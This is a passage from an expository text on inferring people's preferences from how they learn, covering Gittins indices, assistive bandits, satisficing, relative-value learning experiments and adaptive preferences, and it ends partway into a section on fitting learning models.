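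The best policy for a discounted bandit with independent arms uses a number called the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index of the truck is the sure payment per day at which a planner would be indifferent between taking that payment for ever and trying the truck first, with the right to switch to the payment later. In symbols,

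$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]},$$

where $r_t$ is what the truck pays on day $t$ and $\tau$ is her rule for when to stop going there. The optimal policy always chooses the option with the highest index.

For simplicity, suppose the truck has a single cook, whose lunches are either all worth 11 or all worth 1, with equal chance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount weights on an endless run of lunches sum to 10. The best plan is to go once and keep going back only if lunch is worth 11. The expected discounted reward is $0.5 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 1 = 55.5$ and the expected discounted time is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$, so the index is about 10.1. The truck's average is only 6, but she should try it even if the canteen were worth 10, because she can leave a bad cook after one lunch and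 return to a good one every day.

In the original example, each lunch is a separate draw. Suppose the planner knows that each lunch is worth 1 or 11, but initially considers every probability of an 11 equally likely. The indices in the table are converted to this scale from the values for $\gamma = 0.9$ in Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*.

| Truck lunches so far | Her estimate of the truck | Its Gittins index |
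|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 8.03 |
| One 1 | 4.33 | 6.00 |
| Two 1s | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Three 1s | 3.00 | 4.02 |
| Four 1s | 2.67 | 3.49 |

After two bad lunches she thinks the truck is worse than the canteen on average, but she keeps going there because it might still turn out to be better. After the fourth bad lunch, the index drops below 4 and she leaves. Weber points out that such a switch is permanent, because she learns nothing new about the truck while eating at the canteen. One planner in 16 starts with four 1s, and another 3 percent leave after seven lunches with a single 11 among them. At least 9 percent of these planners therefore give up on the better option, even though leaving is the right choice given what they believe.

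So an optimal planner who discounts the future may not be a no-regret learner. If she settles at the canteen, she loses 2 per day on average for as long as she stays. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for an observer who copies the learner's last choice, but it covers only no-regret learners. An observer who copies this planner's choice repeats her mistake every day.

Exploration can also stop while feedback keeps coming in. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who knows that the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price can't help her tell which is right. If she gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximises her expected revenue from the next customer, she will charge exactly 1. She will keep charging it forever, although the best price is 0.78 under the first formula and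 1.33 under the second. An observer who assumed she was an expert would look for a demand curve that makes 1 the best price, and neither formula does. Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of her policy avoid this problem and keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit.

### What staying at the canteen proves

An employee who keeps choosing the canteen does reveal something about her beliefs. If she is greedy, her estimate $m$ of the truck's average is at most 4. If she plans ahead, the truck's index $G$ is at most 4. The index is never lower than the estimate, because she could always go once and stop, so

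$$m \le G \le 4.$$

The planner's bound is tighter in practice. In the table, her estimate had fallen to 2.67 by the time she left. An observer that knows her discount factor and initial beliefs can infer that she thinks the truck is clearly worse, whereas a greedy employee may think it only slightly worse.

This reasoning does not work in reverse for a planner. When she goes to the truck, she may think it is worse on average but want to learn more about it. In Weber's example with two drugs, the optimal choice is the one with the lower estimated success rate, because it has been tried fewer times.

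Neither bound mentions what the truck is really worth to her. Guo and colleagues could infer a true gap from the moment a learner gave up because their learners had tried the arm hundreds of times by then. Here the observer may be looking at the result of a single lunch. (The bounds also assume that she would go to the truck if she thought it was worth the trip, which is not true of someone who has stopped looking because 4 is good enough.)

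### Which further data help

A record of her first lunches helps a good deal. Suppose the observer knows that she is greedy and that lunches at the truck are worth 1 or 11, and initially treats every probability of an 11 as equally likely. If she goes to the truck once and never returns, that lunch must have been a 1. This raises the probability that the truck is worse for her on average from 30 to 51 percent and lowers the observer's estimate of its average from 6 to 4.33. That estimate still makes the truck the better option, which is the opposite of what her choices suggest. If she has never been to the truck, her choices provide no evidence of what its food is like. An observer who sees only her last hundred lunches cannot tell these histories apart. The timing of her choices would also be uninformative if she had followed an explore-then-commit schedule.

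The observer learns more from a forced trial. Suppose the canteen closes for a day, and everybody who gave up on the truck after one bad lunch has to go back. Half of them get an 11, which raises their average to 6, and they return the next day by choice. The observer can infer how good each person's lunch was from where she eats afterwards. Some will have bad luck later and leave again, but about a third of those who had given up now stay with the truck for good. It is best not to hold the trial too late, because after three bad lunches a single 11 raises a person's average only to 3.5. She then returns to the canteen however good her lunch was, and the observer learns nothing from that day.

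Forced trials can also distinguish a lack of experience from a dislike of risk. Suppose some employees value a lunch at the logarithm of the numbers above. The canteen is then worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the truck an average of $(\ln 1 + \ln 11)/2 \approx 1.20$, so these employees prefer the canteen even when they know both options fully. If they gave up on the truck after one bad lunch, none of them returns to it by choice after the canteen's closure, whereas half of the others do. The test is weaker for a single employee, because anyone who gets another 1 goes back to the canteen.

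Accidents, like a closed canteen, can lead people to try options they usually pass over. A friend brings lunch from the truck, or a viewer who avoids thrillers watches one on a plane. Variety in people's circumstances helps too. Banihashem and colleagues cite work showing that greedy learning can succeed when situations vary enough and what people learn in one carries over to others, though only under strong assumptions.

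The observer can also learn from changes to the canteen. If its lunches gradually get worse, a greedy employee whose only truck lunch was a 1 stays until the canteen is worth less than 1. A planner who has had four bad truck lunches leaves once the canteen drops below 3.49, provided she expects it to stay at that level. She switches at the truck's Gittins index, which is defined by this kind of comparison with a guaranteed reward. The observer can therefore measure her belief from when she switches, whereas her routine gave only an upper limit. The canteen's decline also sends her back to the truck, where she can find out whether she was right.

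### An assistant that can step in

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an observer that can arrange such trials. In each round, a person requests an arm based on the arms and payoffs she has seen so far. A robot receives the request and chooses which arm to pull, which may be a different one. She then sees which arm the robot pulled and the payoff. The robot never sees a payoff, so it has to infer from her requests which arm is best. It aims to keep the total loss low.

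This is easy if she already knows what she wants and only makes random mistakes. The robot pulls the arm she has asked for most often. If she asks for the better of two arms 70 percent of the time and the gap between them is 0.3, the expected loss over all future rounds is at most

$$\frac{0.3}{(\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.3})^2} \approx 3.6.$$

The same robot can fail completely if she is a greedy learner. Chan and colleagues prove this with one arm of known value and one of unknown value, like the canteen and the truck. Once she asks for the known arm and the robot pulls it, she learns nothing that would change her request, so she keeps making it, and each repetition makes the robot more certain.

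To fix this, the robot can pull every arm from time to time, whatever she asks for. If these forced trials continue forever but become increasingly rare, her averages approach the true values, and the average reward lost to the trials goes to zero. In all other rounds, the robot still pulls the arm she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the overall average loss goes to zero for any learner who asks most often for the arm with the highest average so far. The robot does not need to know anything else about how she learns, but it may be slow to adapt. If she spent 500 days asking for the canteen, she may have to ask for the truck for another 500 before the robot follows her.

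### Poor learners who are easy to help

A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to assist than one who learns well. Consider win-stay-lose-shift, a rule for arms that pay either 1 or 0. A person following it asks for the same arm again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. With two arms that pay 80 and 40 percent of the time, she chooses the better one in only 75 percent of rounds, however long she plays, and averages 0.1 less per round than if she always chose it. But the robot can infer from each request exactly what the last pull paid. It can therefore run the best bandit algorithm on those payoffs and use her requests only as a record of them. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can do as well as an optimal learner who sees the payoffs directly.

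More generally, how well the robot can do is limited by how informative the person's requests are. To identify the best of four arms with 90 percent reliability, the robot needs requests that contain at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best. Thompson sampling is an effective way to learn alone, but it chooses arms using random draws, which makes its choices harder to interpret.

Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist several kinds of learner in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the arm with the best average 90 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The upper-credible-limit rule, which psychologists have used to model people, adds some noise and a bonus for uncertainty. The table shows how much reward the robot added compared with leaving the learner alone.

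| Learner | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a total regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The Gittins learner was already near the optimum, and the imperfectly trained robot made its results worse. Treating a learner as an expert did harm in four of five cases. In a separate test without assistance, an observer who treated an epsilon-greedy or Thompson learner as an expert estimated the payoffs less accurately after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

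The middle column is the most useful in practice because nobody knows exactly how a real person learns. A robot trained on epsilon-greedy learners helped all the learners that had room to improve. But training on the wrong model did not always help, and a robot trained on Gittins learners left the win-stay-lose-shift learner 2.21 worse off.

In another version, the robot decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. When trained on a learner, it first tried the arms evenly so she could form good estimates, then let her choose to see which she liked, and finally pulled that arm itself. When trained on someone who already knew the best arm, it skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was much less useful here, because the robot could see the person's choices only by letting her make them, including the bad ones.

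All of these learners were programs, and the robot could override them at will. A later extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), adds people who dislike variable payoffs and lets the robot observe how much each arm's payoffs vary. In the food truck example, a robot that assumed everyone wants the highest average payoff would keep sending risk-averse employees to a place they have good reason to avoid.

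### When the assistant changes what it measures

Few real assistants can override a person's choice, but many can influence it. Banihashem and colleagues describe research on incentivised exploration, in which a platform gets its users to try things for the benefit of later users. The platform can pay them, or it can hide the full history and show only a recommendation. Payments can also be used to measure beliefs. A greedy employee who values the truck at 1 and the canteen at 4 will try the truck for any payment above 3, so the smallest sum she accepts reveals her estimate. Hiding the history makes her choices harder to interpret, because they then depend partly on what the platform tells her.

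Economists face the same problem when they estimate demand. *Learning Models* points out that when consumers are still learning, the parameters of a demand curve depend on their information as well as their tastes, and advertising can shift those parameters. In the lunch example, suppose an assistant knows who is cooking and picks the day of an employee's first visit to the truck. She has an 80 percent chance of staying with the truck permanently if it picks a good day, and no chance if it picks a bad one. An observer who later treats her settled choice as a preference is largely measuring the assistant's decision.

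This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. An employee's choices are perfectly predictable once she has settled on the canteen, but not while she is still trying the truck. If developers train an assistant to predict choices, or to make suggestions that people accept, it will score well by suggesting the canteen every day. Each acceptance looks like further evidence that she prefers the canteen. Chan and colleagues avoided this by training their robot on the simulated person's true payoffs, which the developers of a real assistant cannot observe.

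In the lunch example, the truck averages 6 no matter what anyone does, so an assistant that brings the diner's estimate closer to 6 is helping her discover her preferences. But some tastes grow with exposure. A viewer who sits through ten slow films may come to enjoy them because she has watched ten, and forced trials would then create part of the preference they seem to uncover. Discovery and acquired taste predict different timing. Under the averaging rule, half of those who left after one bad lunch return after a single forced trial, whereas an acquired taste should bring people back gradually over many trials. Even if the timing showed that someone's taste had changed, we would still have to decide whether the assistant should serve her earlier taste or the one it gave her.

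## When people settle for what they have come to expect

The employees who gave up on the food truck had a false impression of it. Even without bad luck, people can stay with a worse option because what they already have seems good enough. In that case, there may be no false belief for the observer to correct.

### Taking the first good offer

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people often look for a satisfactory option because finding the best one would take more knowledge and calculation than they can manage. His example is a man selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before he receives the next. If he considers anything above $15,000 satisfactory, he will take an offer of $16,000, even though he would prefer $25,000. Economists now call this satisficing, and the $15,000 is his aspiration level.

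Nobody would conclude from the sale that the man did not want $25,000, because we already know that people prefer more money to less. An observer has no such knowledge about lunches or films. If it assumes that people choose near-optimally, it will rank whatever a person settled for above everything she passed over.

A seller who knew the chances of every future offer could calculate the lowest price to accept each day. Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and he has to sell by a certain day. On the last day he must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so the day before he should refuse anything lower. That plan brings him $16,000 on average, so two days before the deadline he should refuse anything below $16,000. Simon thought that ordinary sellers do something cruder, starting with a high price and adjusting it as they watch the offers.

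More generally, Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when she easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she does not. A dissatisfied person can also look at more options, and he expected persistent people to do this more. How soon someone settles is therefore poor evidence of how demanding she is, because a person who settles quickly may have low standards or may have found something good early.

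### A hundred lunches at the canteen

In a simple model of a moving aspiration level, a person compares each payoff $r_t$ with her current aspiration $A_t$. She repeats her choice if the payoff reaches that level and switches if it doesn't. Her aspiration then moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the payoff:

$$A_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)A_t + \lambda r_t.$$

Suppose a canteen lunch (option $a$) is worth 4 to her and a lunch at the bakery next door (option $b$) is worth 6. She starts at the canteen with an aspiration of 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Her first lunch is better than she hoped, so she goes back. Her aspiration rises to 3.5, then to 3.75, and keeps approaching 4 without passing it. The canteen never disappoints her, so after a hundred lunches she still has not tried the bakery.

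An observer who takes her to be Boltzmann-rational gives this record the likelihood

$$L_{\text{Boltzmann}}(R) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[R(a)-R(b)]\big)}\right)^{100}.$$

This increases as $R(a)$ exceeds $R(b)$ by more. With $\beta = 1$, if she preferred the canteen by less than 3.5, a run this long would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Under her true rewards, the likelihood is about $10^{-92}$, so this observer considers those rewards practically impossible.

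Now take an observer who knows that she is a satisficer with a starting aspiration of 3, and who allows for a small probability $\epsilon$ that she breaks her rule on any given day. She had 99 opportunities to switch and took none of them, so

$$L_{\text{satisficing}}(R) = \begin{cases}(1-\epsilon)^{99} & \text{if } R(a) \ge 3,\\ \epsilon^{99} & \text{if } R(a) < 3.\end{cases}$$

(If canteen lunches were worth less than 3, her aspiration would fall towards their value without reaching it, and every return would break the rule.) The bakery's value does not appear in this formula. If the observer thought beforehand that the bakery was equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, whatever the canteen was worth, it should still think so after a hundred lunches.

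Then the canteen changes its supplier, and the value of its lunches drops to 2. She was expecting almost exactly 4, so the next day she tries the bakery. By then her aspiration has fallen to 3. The bakery gives her 6, and she stays. If the observer knows what canteen lunches were worth before and after the change, each return to the bakery multiplies the satisficing likelihood by $1-\epsilon$ if $R(b)$ is at least 3 and by $\epsilon$ if it is lower. After a few days, the observer can almost rule out values below 3, and the probability that the bakery is better than the old canteen rises from 60 to 86 percent. It does not reach 100 percent because she would also have stayed if bakery lunches had been worth 3.5.

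An observer who assumes that she is nearly optimal draws the wrong conclusion from the switch. With a large $\beta$, the whole record fits almost perfectly if a bakery lunch is worth between 2 and 4, worse than the old canteen lunch and better than the new one. The error would show if the canteen lunch went back to 4. An optimal agent with those tastes would return to the canteen, but the satisficer would stay at the bakery because it still meets her aspiration, by now close to 6. She would then have chosen the canteen at one time and the bakery at another, although the two lunches were worth 4 and 6 both times.

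As with the food truck, an observer would have learned her ranking much sooner if the canteen had closed for a day. Her aspiration was about 4, so she would have stayed at the bakery afterwards only if it was worth about 4 or more.

### What if expectations change how lunch feels?

In this model, her aspiration level only determines when she stops looking. A bakery lunch was worth 6 to her all along, and an assistant that took her there earlier would have helped her. But expectations may also affect how much she enjoys what she gets. Suppose the reward she feels is the payoff minus her aspiration, $r_t - A_t$. That reward is then 1 for her first canteen lunch, less than 0.01 for her eighth, and −2 for a canteen lunch after a long spell at the bakery. No single number fits all three, so a method that assumes a fixed reward for each option cannot give a correct answer.

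The observer can avoid this problem by treating the learner's aspiration as part of the state, so that the reward depends on both the lunch and what she is used to. Her choices alone do not show whether this is necessary. A payoff reaches her aspiration exactly when the felt reward is zero or more, so she repeats or switches lunches at the same points whether or not the reward depends on her aspiration.

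However, the two descriptions differ in what would be good for her. Suppose the bakery charges a one-time joining fee of 10, and she discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. If her rewards are fixed, leaving the canteen brings her 2 more every day, which is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ in total, so she should pay. If she feels only the difference from her aspiration, the benefit also halves every day as she gets used to the bakery. It is then worth $2/(1-0.9\times 0.5) \approx 3.6$, so she should not pay. Whether she would pay is therefore some evidence of which description fits her, provided she knows what the bakery is like and foresees how quickly she will get used to it.

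Adding up felt rewards without discounting gives a stranger result. Each one equals the change in her aspiration divided by $\lambda$, so the sum over $T$ days is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - A_t) = \frac{A_{T+1}-A_1}{\lambda}.$$

This is a form of reward shaping with $A/\lambda$ as the potential. What she ate along the way matters only by affecting the level she is used to at the end.

Asking an employee for advice may reveal more than watching where she eats. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) describes someone who chooses a restaurant every day. She uses her memory to judge how good each restaurant is, but that memory also changes what she wants, since she may tire of a restaurant or grow attached to it. If a guest with only one day in town asks for the best restaurant, she can answer from her information alone, and may recommend one she is skipping today because she ate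 there yesterday. An employee who knows both the canteen and the bakery could likewise recommend the bakery on a day when she is content with the canteen, but one who has never been to the bakery can't help the guest or the observer.

### When a moving aspiration finds the best option

Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out when a satisficer ends up with the best option anyway. Their decision maker scores each option by adding up its past payoffs, after subtracting her current aspiration from each. An untried option scores zero, and she picks the option with the highest score. Her aspiration moves towards the best average payoff that any option has given her so far, rather than following her latest payoff.

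If the employee starts at the canteen with an aspiration of 3 and moves it halfway towards the value of each lunch, she gets stuck there again. After one lunch her aspiration is 3.5 and the canteen scores 0.5, which is higher than the bakery's zero. The canteen's score stays positive from then on, so she never tries the bakery. If she starts with an aspiration of 10 instead, it falls to 7 after her first canteen lunch, the canteen scores −3, and she tries the bakery. Her aspiration then drops to 6.5, which gives the bakery a score of −0.5 and the canteen −2.5. Both disappoint her, but the bakery disappoints her less, so she goes there every day while her aspiration falls towards 6.

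Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that this also works with random payoffs. For any given set of options whose payoffs have finite variance, if her aspiration starts high enough, the share of her choices that go to the best option approaches 100 percent with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The high start makes her try every option often enough for the averages to become accurate. But no single starting level is high enough for every set of options.

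Their other theorem removes this limitation. In it, she occasionally raises her aspiration to a fixed amount above the best average so far. If she keeps doing this, but more and more rarely, then with probability 1 she ends up choosing the best option almost all the time, wherever she started. The employee who has had 49 canteen lunches and suddenly expects 5 gives the canteen a score of −49 and goes to the bakery. An observer may see this habit in the record, because she will sometimes leave an option whose payoffs have not dropped. If she never does, the fact that she sticks with an option is much weaker evidence that it is the best.

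The result depends on her judging old experiences by her current standards. If she remembers only her disappointment at the time, a very high starting aspiration can give the best option such a bad score that she never returns to it, although the theorem about occasional ambition still holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar result when options resemble one another, as neighbouring prices do. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* shows that this does not hold in general. With one class of similarity function, the learner ends up choosing only options at the extremes. Changing both the similarity function and the way aspirations adapt can restore the result.

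Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied a learner who becomes more likely to repeat a choice when its payoff exceeds her aspiration and less likely when it falls short. Letting the aspiration follow her payoffs can help, because it keeps her from being dissatisfied with even the best option. But it can also lead to lasting probability matching, in which she chooses options roughly in proportion to how often they succeed. If one option pays 1 on 80 percent of days and the other on 20 percent, a matching learner picks the better one 80 percent of the time and averages 0.68 per day, when always picking it would average 0.80. An observer could still tell which option was better for her, but would be wrong to interpret her continued choice of the other one as exploration.

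### Good losses and bad gains

To test whether expectations affect the values people learn, psychologists teach participants about options in one setting, then let them choose in another. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) had 28 people choose between abstract symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In a gain pair, one symbol paid €0.50 on 75 percent of trials and the other on 25 percent. In a loss pair, the symbols cost €0.50 with the same two probabilities. Otherwise, participants neither won nor lost money. For half of the pairs, they also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen.

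Each pair came up 24 times per session. After four sessions, participants chose between all combinations of the last session's eight symbols, without feedback. When they had seen the outcomes of both symbols in a pair during learning, they chose the better symbol of the loss pair more often than the worse symbol of the gain pair. They therefore favoured a symbol that lost 12.5 cents on average over one that earned 12.5 cents on average.

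Palminteri and colleagues explain this with a small change to the usual learning rule. The participant keeps a running estimate $V$ of how well a pair pays on average and subtracts it from each payoff before updating the value $Q$ of the symbol she chose:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - V - Q).$$

Here $V$ serves as a separate aspiration level for each pair. The table shows how this affects the two symbols. The last column gives the values in the model that Palminteri and colleagues fitted to choices with full feedback.

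| Symbol | Average payoff | Average of its pair | Difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse one of a gain pair | +12.5 cents | +25 cents | −12.5 cents | −4.8 cents |
| Better one of a loss pair | −12.5 cents | −25 cents | +12.5 cents | +4.9 cents |

Learning in this way can help people avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, which gives an ordinary learner little reason to continue. But nothing is a good result compared with an expected loss, and participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win. Brain scans also fitted the relative model better than the absolute one. With full feedback, the ventral striatum, a region that normally responds to rewards, responded to avoided losses too. One weakness of the experiment is that no money depended on the final choices, although the experimenters asked participants to choose as if it did.

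Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found a similar effect for the size of payoffs. Sixty people learned about four pairs of symbols. Each pair involved gains or losses of either €1 or 10 cents, which occurred 75 percent of the time for one symbol and 25 percent for the other. The better symbol of the 10-cent gain pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 gain pair was worth 25 cents. In the final test, participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71 percent of the comparisons it appeared in, and the 25-cent symbol in only 41 percent. Direct comparisons between symbols confirmed that participants could prefer a symbol that was worth less.

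Bavard and colleagues fitted a model in which people learn from a mixture of two rewards. One is the actual payoff in euros. The other is relative and counts the better outcome of a pair as 1 and the worse as 0, whatever the amounts. If $\omega$ is the weight on the relative reward, the two symbols have the values

$$0.75\,\omega + 0.075\,(1-\omega) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\,\omega + 0.25\,(1-\omega) = 0.25,$$

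so the less valuable symbol looks better once $\omega$ exceeds about 0.26. The average weight was 0.50. At that weight the symbol worth 7.5 cents has a learned value of about 0.41, well above the other's 0.25.

Practice made this bias stronger. A purely absolute model predicted choices better than a purely relative one in the first half of the learning trials, but worse in the second half. Participants with a higher $\omega$ were better at learning the 10-cent pairs but worse at choosing the more valuable symbol in the final test. Several methods of inferring rewards give more weight to late choices because a practised learner should know her options better. Participants in these experiments did get better at choosing within each pair, but their later choices were a worse guide to how symbols from different pairs compared.

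### How robust is the effect, and what causes it?

Other studies have found similar biases. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) reports that when two options had identical reward histories, people preferred the one they had learned about next to a poor alternative. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found this preference in about 65 percent of participants the first time they chose between two such options. Over all four repetitions of the choice, the trend remained but was no longer statistically significant, so the effect between equally good options may be fairly fragile.

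The broader tendency to rescale payoffs seems widespread. A project report from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a study in which it was highly consistent across eleven countries, while risk aversion varied. According to the research institute Bordeaux Neurocampus, rats also learn relative values. The six experiments in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) fit better with people placing each payoff on a scale from the worst to the best available than with the popular idea that they divide it by the value of the alternatives.

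*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) accounts for the same choices without rescaling. In its model, people receive the payoff and also reward themselves for reaching their goal of getting the best available outcome. This model and one with rescaling both described the choices of 75 participants adequately. When choosing between a good option from a loss setting and a poor one from a gain setting, these participants picked the objectively better one only 40 percent of the time.

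Habit may be a still simpler explanation. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that choosing an option makes a person more likely to choose it again, regardless of the reward. Suppose a person learns about two options that each succeed 70 percent of the time, one paired with an option that succeeds 20 percent of the time and the other with one that succeeds 50 percent. She identifies the better option sooner in the easier pair, so she picks it more often and later prefers it to the other 70 percent option out of habit. Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six earlier datasets with 350 more, including those of Bavard and colleagues. A model that combined ordinary reward learning with repetition outperformed every alternative they tested, including several forms of rescaling and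 the model with internal rewards.

This is the broadest comparison so far, and it makes habit a serious alternative to payoff rescaling. Habit could also explain why Palminteri and colleagues saw the reversal only with full feedback, the condition in which participants chose the better symbol of each pair most often. However, Wagner and colleagues limit their conclusion to stable environments, and a person could both form habits and rescale payoffs.

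An observer needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different correction. If people store relative values, the observer can add back what they were used to, provided it knows where they learned those values. If they reward themselves for choosing well, part of their enjoyment depended on the alternatives and disappears when those change. If they repeat choices out of habit, the observer should give less weight to each repetition, because a person's hundredth lunch in the same canteen is partly a result of the previous 99.

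### Which preference to serve

Experimenters can call a choice a mistake because they know what each symbol pays and assume that participants want money. An assistant that helps the employee find lunch has no such standard for judging her choices. She is content with the canteen, but after a week at the bakery she might not want to go back. The assistant has to decide whether to serve the preference she has or the one she would have with wider experience.

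The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called these "adaptive preferences". He objected to taking them at face value because a person's limited options helped to produce the preference, so satisfying it is poor evidence that the options were good enough. He did not object when someone decides, knowing what she is giving up, to want what she can have.

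Elster also used reversibility to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose the employee eats at the bakery for a month, has only the canteen for the next month, and can then choose again. If she goes straight back to the bakery, she has probably learned something about it. If she is happy to stay at the canteen, her preference seems to follow whatever is available. The test can mislead because a satisficer with fixed tastes might also stay at the canteen once her aspiration has dropped to 4. The observer could ask which place she would recommend to a guest, since by then she knows both.

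The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting poverty or subjection may come to desire only what seems possible and take pleasure in small improvements, so a measure based on satisfaction will make their situation look better than it is. He proposed judging people's situations instead by what they are actually able to do and be. Suppose two employees would get the same reward from every lunch, but the first has an aspiration of 3 and the second has an aspiration of 5.5. Only the second complains about a canteen lunch worth 4. If the company improves lunches for those who complain, the first employee gets nothing. She may not have chosen her low expectations. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) models aspirations that people inherit socially or that change slowly with experience.

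Overruling her for this reason is open to a serious charge of paternalism, because anyone who wants to override someone's choice can claim that she would choose differently if she knew more. The satisficing model alone does not support that claim. Under the model, the observer is as uncertain about the bakery after a hundred canteen lunches as it was at the start. Her low aspiration is therefore a reason to doubt that she prefers the canteen, but not evidence that she would prefer the bakery. It is also unclear how much experience is enough. Someone used to lunches worth 6 has adapted too, and her disappointment with a lunch worth 4 is not obviously a better guide than the other employee's contentment.

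Wider experience can also do harm. If the employee feels only the difference between a lunch and her aspiration, a single day at the bakery feels like 2 and raises her aspiration from 4 to 5. Back at the canteen, her lunches feel like −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on. These add up to −2, which cancels the gain from the bakery. Gilboa and Schmeidler make a related point about parents who could choose their child's aspiration level. If it is too low, the child settles for poor options, and if it is too high, the child is constantly frustrated and may reject good ones.

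How far the assistant should go therefore depends partly on how her aspiration works. If it only determines when she stops looking, information about the bakery helps her get more of what she already values, and offering it is hardly paternalistic. If it changes what she feels, the assistant should first check that she could afford to keep going to the bakery. In both cases, offering her a free lunch respects her judgement more than making a change on her behalf. But people who have learned to expect little may be the most likely to refuse, so an assistant that only makes offers will tend to miss the people Sen had in mind. Making the bakery the default for a week, with an easy way to opt out, would reach more of them but interfere more with their choices.

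## What data on human learners show

Someone eating at the canteen for the hundredth time may still be learning, have fallen into a habit or expect nothing better. Proofs and simulated learners cannot tell an observer which is true, because that depends on how people really learn. Researchers have fitted learning models to people's choices in laboratories, supermarkets, clinics and online auctions. A close fit shows that a model predicts what people choose. Researchers can check whether it also recovers what people want only if they already know what those people want, which they did not in most of these studies.

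### Fitting a learner in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols, and the experimenter records each choice and its reward. The usual model combines two formulas that Rawat and Rust review. Because there are no later states, the Q-learning update reduces to $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)]$. The person then chooses the next symbol by the Boltzmann formula, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(a))$.

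Fitting the model means searching for the learning rate $\alpha$ and the reliability $\beta$ that make her recorded choices most probable.

Her choices depend on how much the money is worth to her, which the experimenter does not see. Suppose that winning a euro is worth 1 to her and $\beta$ is 4. If it were worth 2 and $\beta$ were 2, her estimates $Q$ would be twice as large in every round, provided they start at zero, because the update is linear. The products $\beta Q$ would stay the same, and so would all her choice probabilities. Even with an endless record of her choices, the experimenter could not tell whether she cares a lot about money but chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully.

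Experimenters can avoid the problem by measuring rewards in euros and letting $\beta$ account for the rest. This works if they want to predict choices or compare the gaps between one person's options, but they can't use it to learn which of two people wants something more.

Short records also make it hard to separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$. Suppose a slow but careful learner ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$) and a fast but careless one ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$) each choose between a symbol that gives a reward of 1 every time and another that remains untried at a value of 0. After one win, both repeat their choice with probability 73 percent. After two wins, the probabilities are 87 and 82 percent, and an experimenter would need to see roughly 200 choices made at that point to tell the learners apart. After ten wins, the probabilities are 99.9 and 88 percent, and a few dozen choices are enough.

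Researchers check for such problems with a test called parameter recovery. They simulate learners with known $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fit the model to the simulated choices and see whether they get the same values back. If they do, the experiment could measure these parameters in people who learn as the model assumes. To test that assumption, researchers compare how well different models predict real choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. The result depends on which models they include. Rescaled payoffs seemed a good explanation of people's choices between symbols until Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel added habit to the comparison.

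More fundamentally, these experiments provide little evidence about inferring rewards because the experimenter knows the reward for every choice and infers how the person learns. An IRL observer usually can't see the rewards and has to infer them. Fitted learning rates could give such an observer a sensible starting point, but a model that fits well when the rewards are known may still do badly when they are hidden.

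### Mistake or mood

Economists use the same choice formula but interpret its randomness differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, a person always picks what is best for her at that moment. Her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that matters to her, such as her mood.

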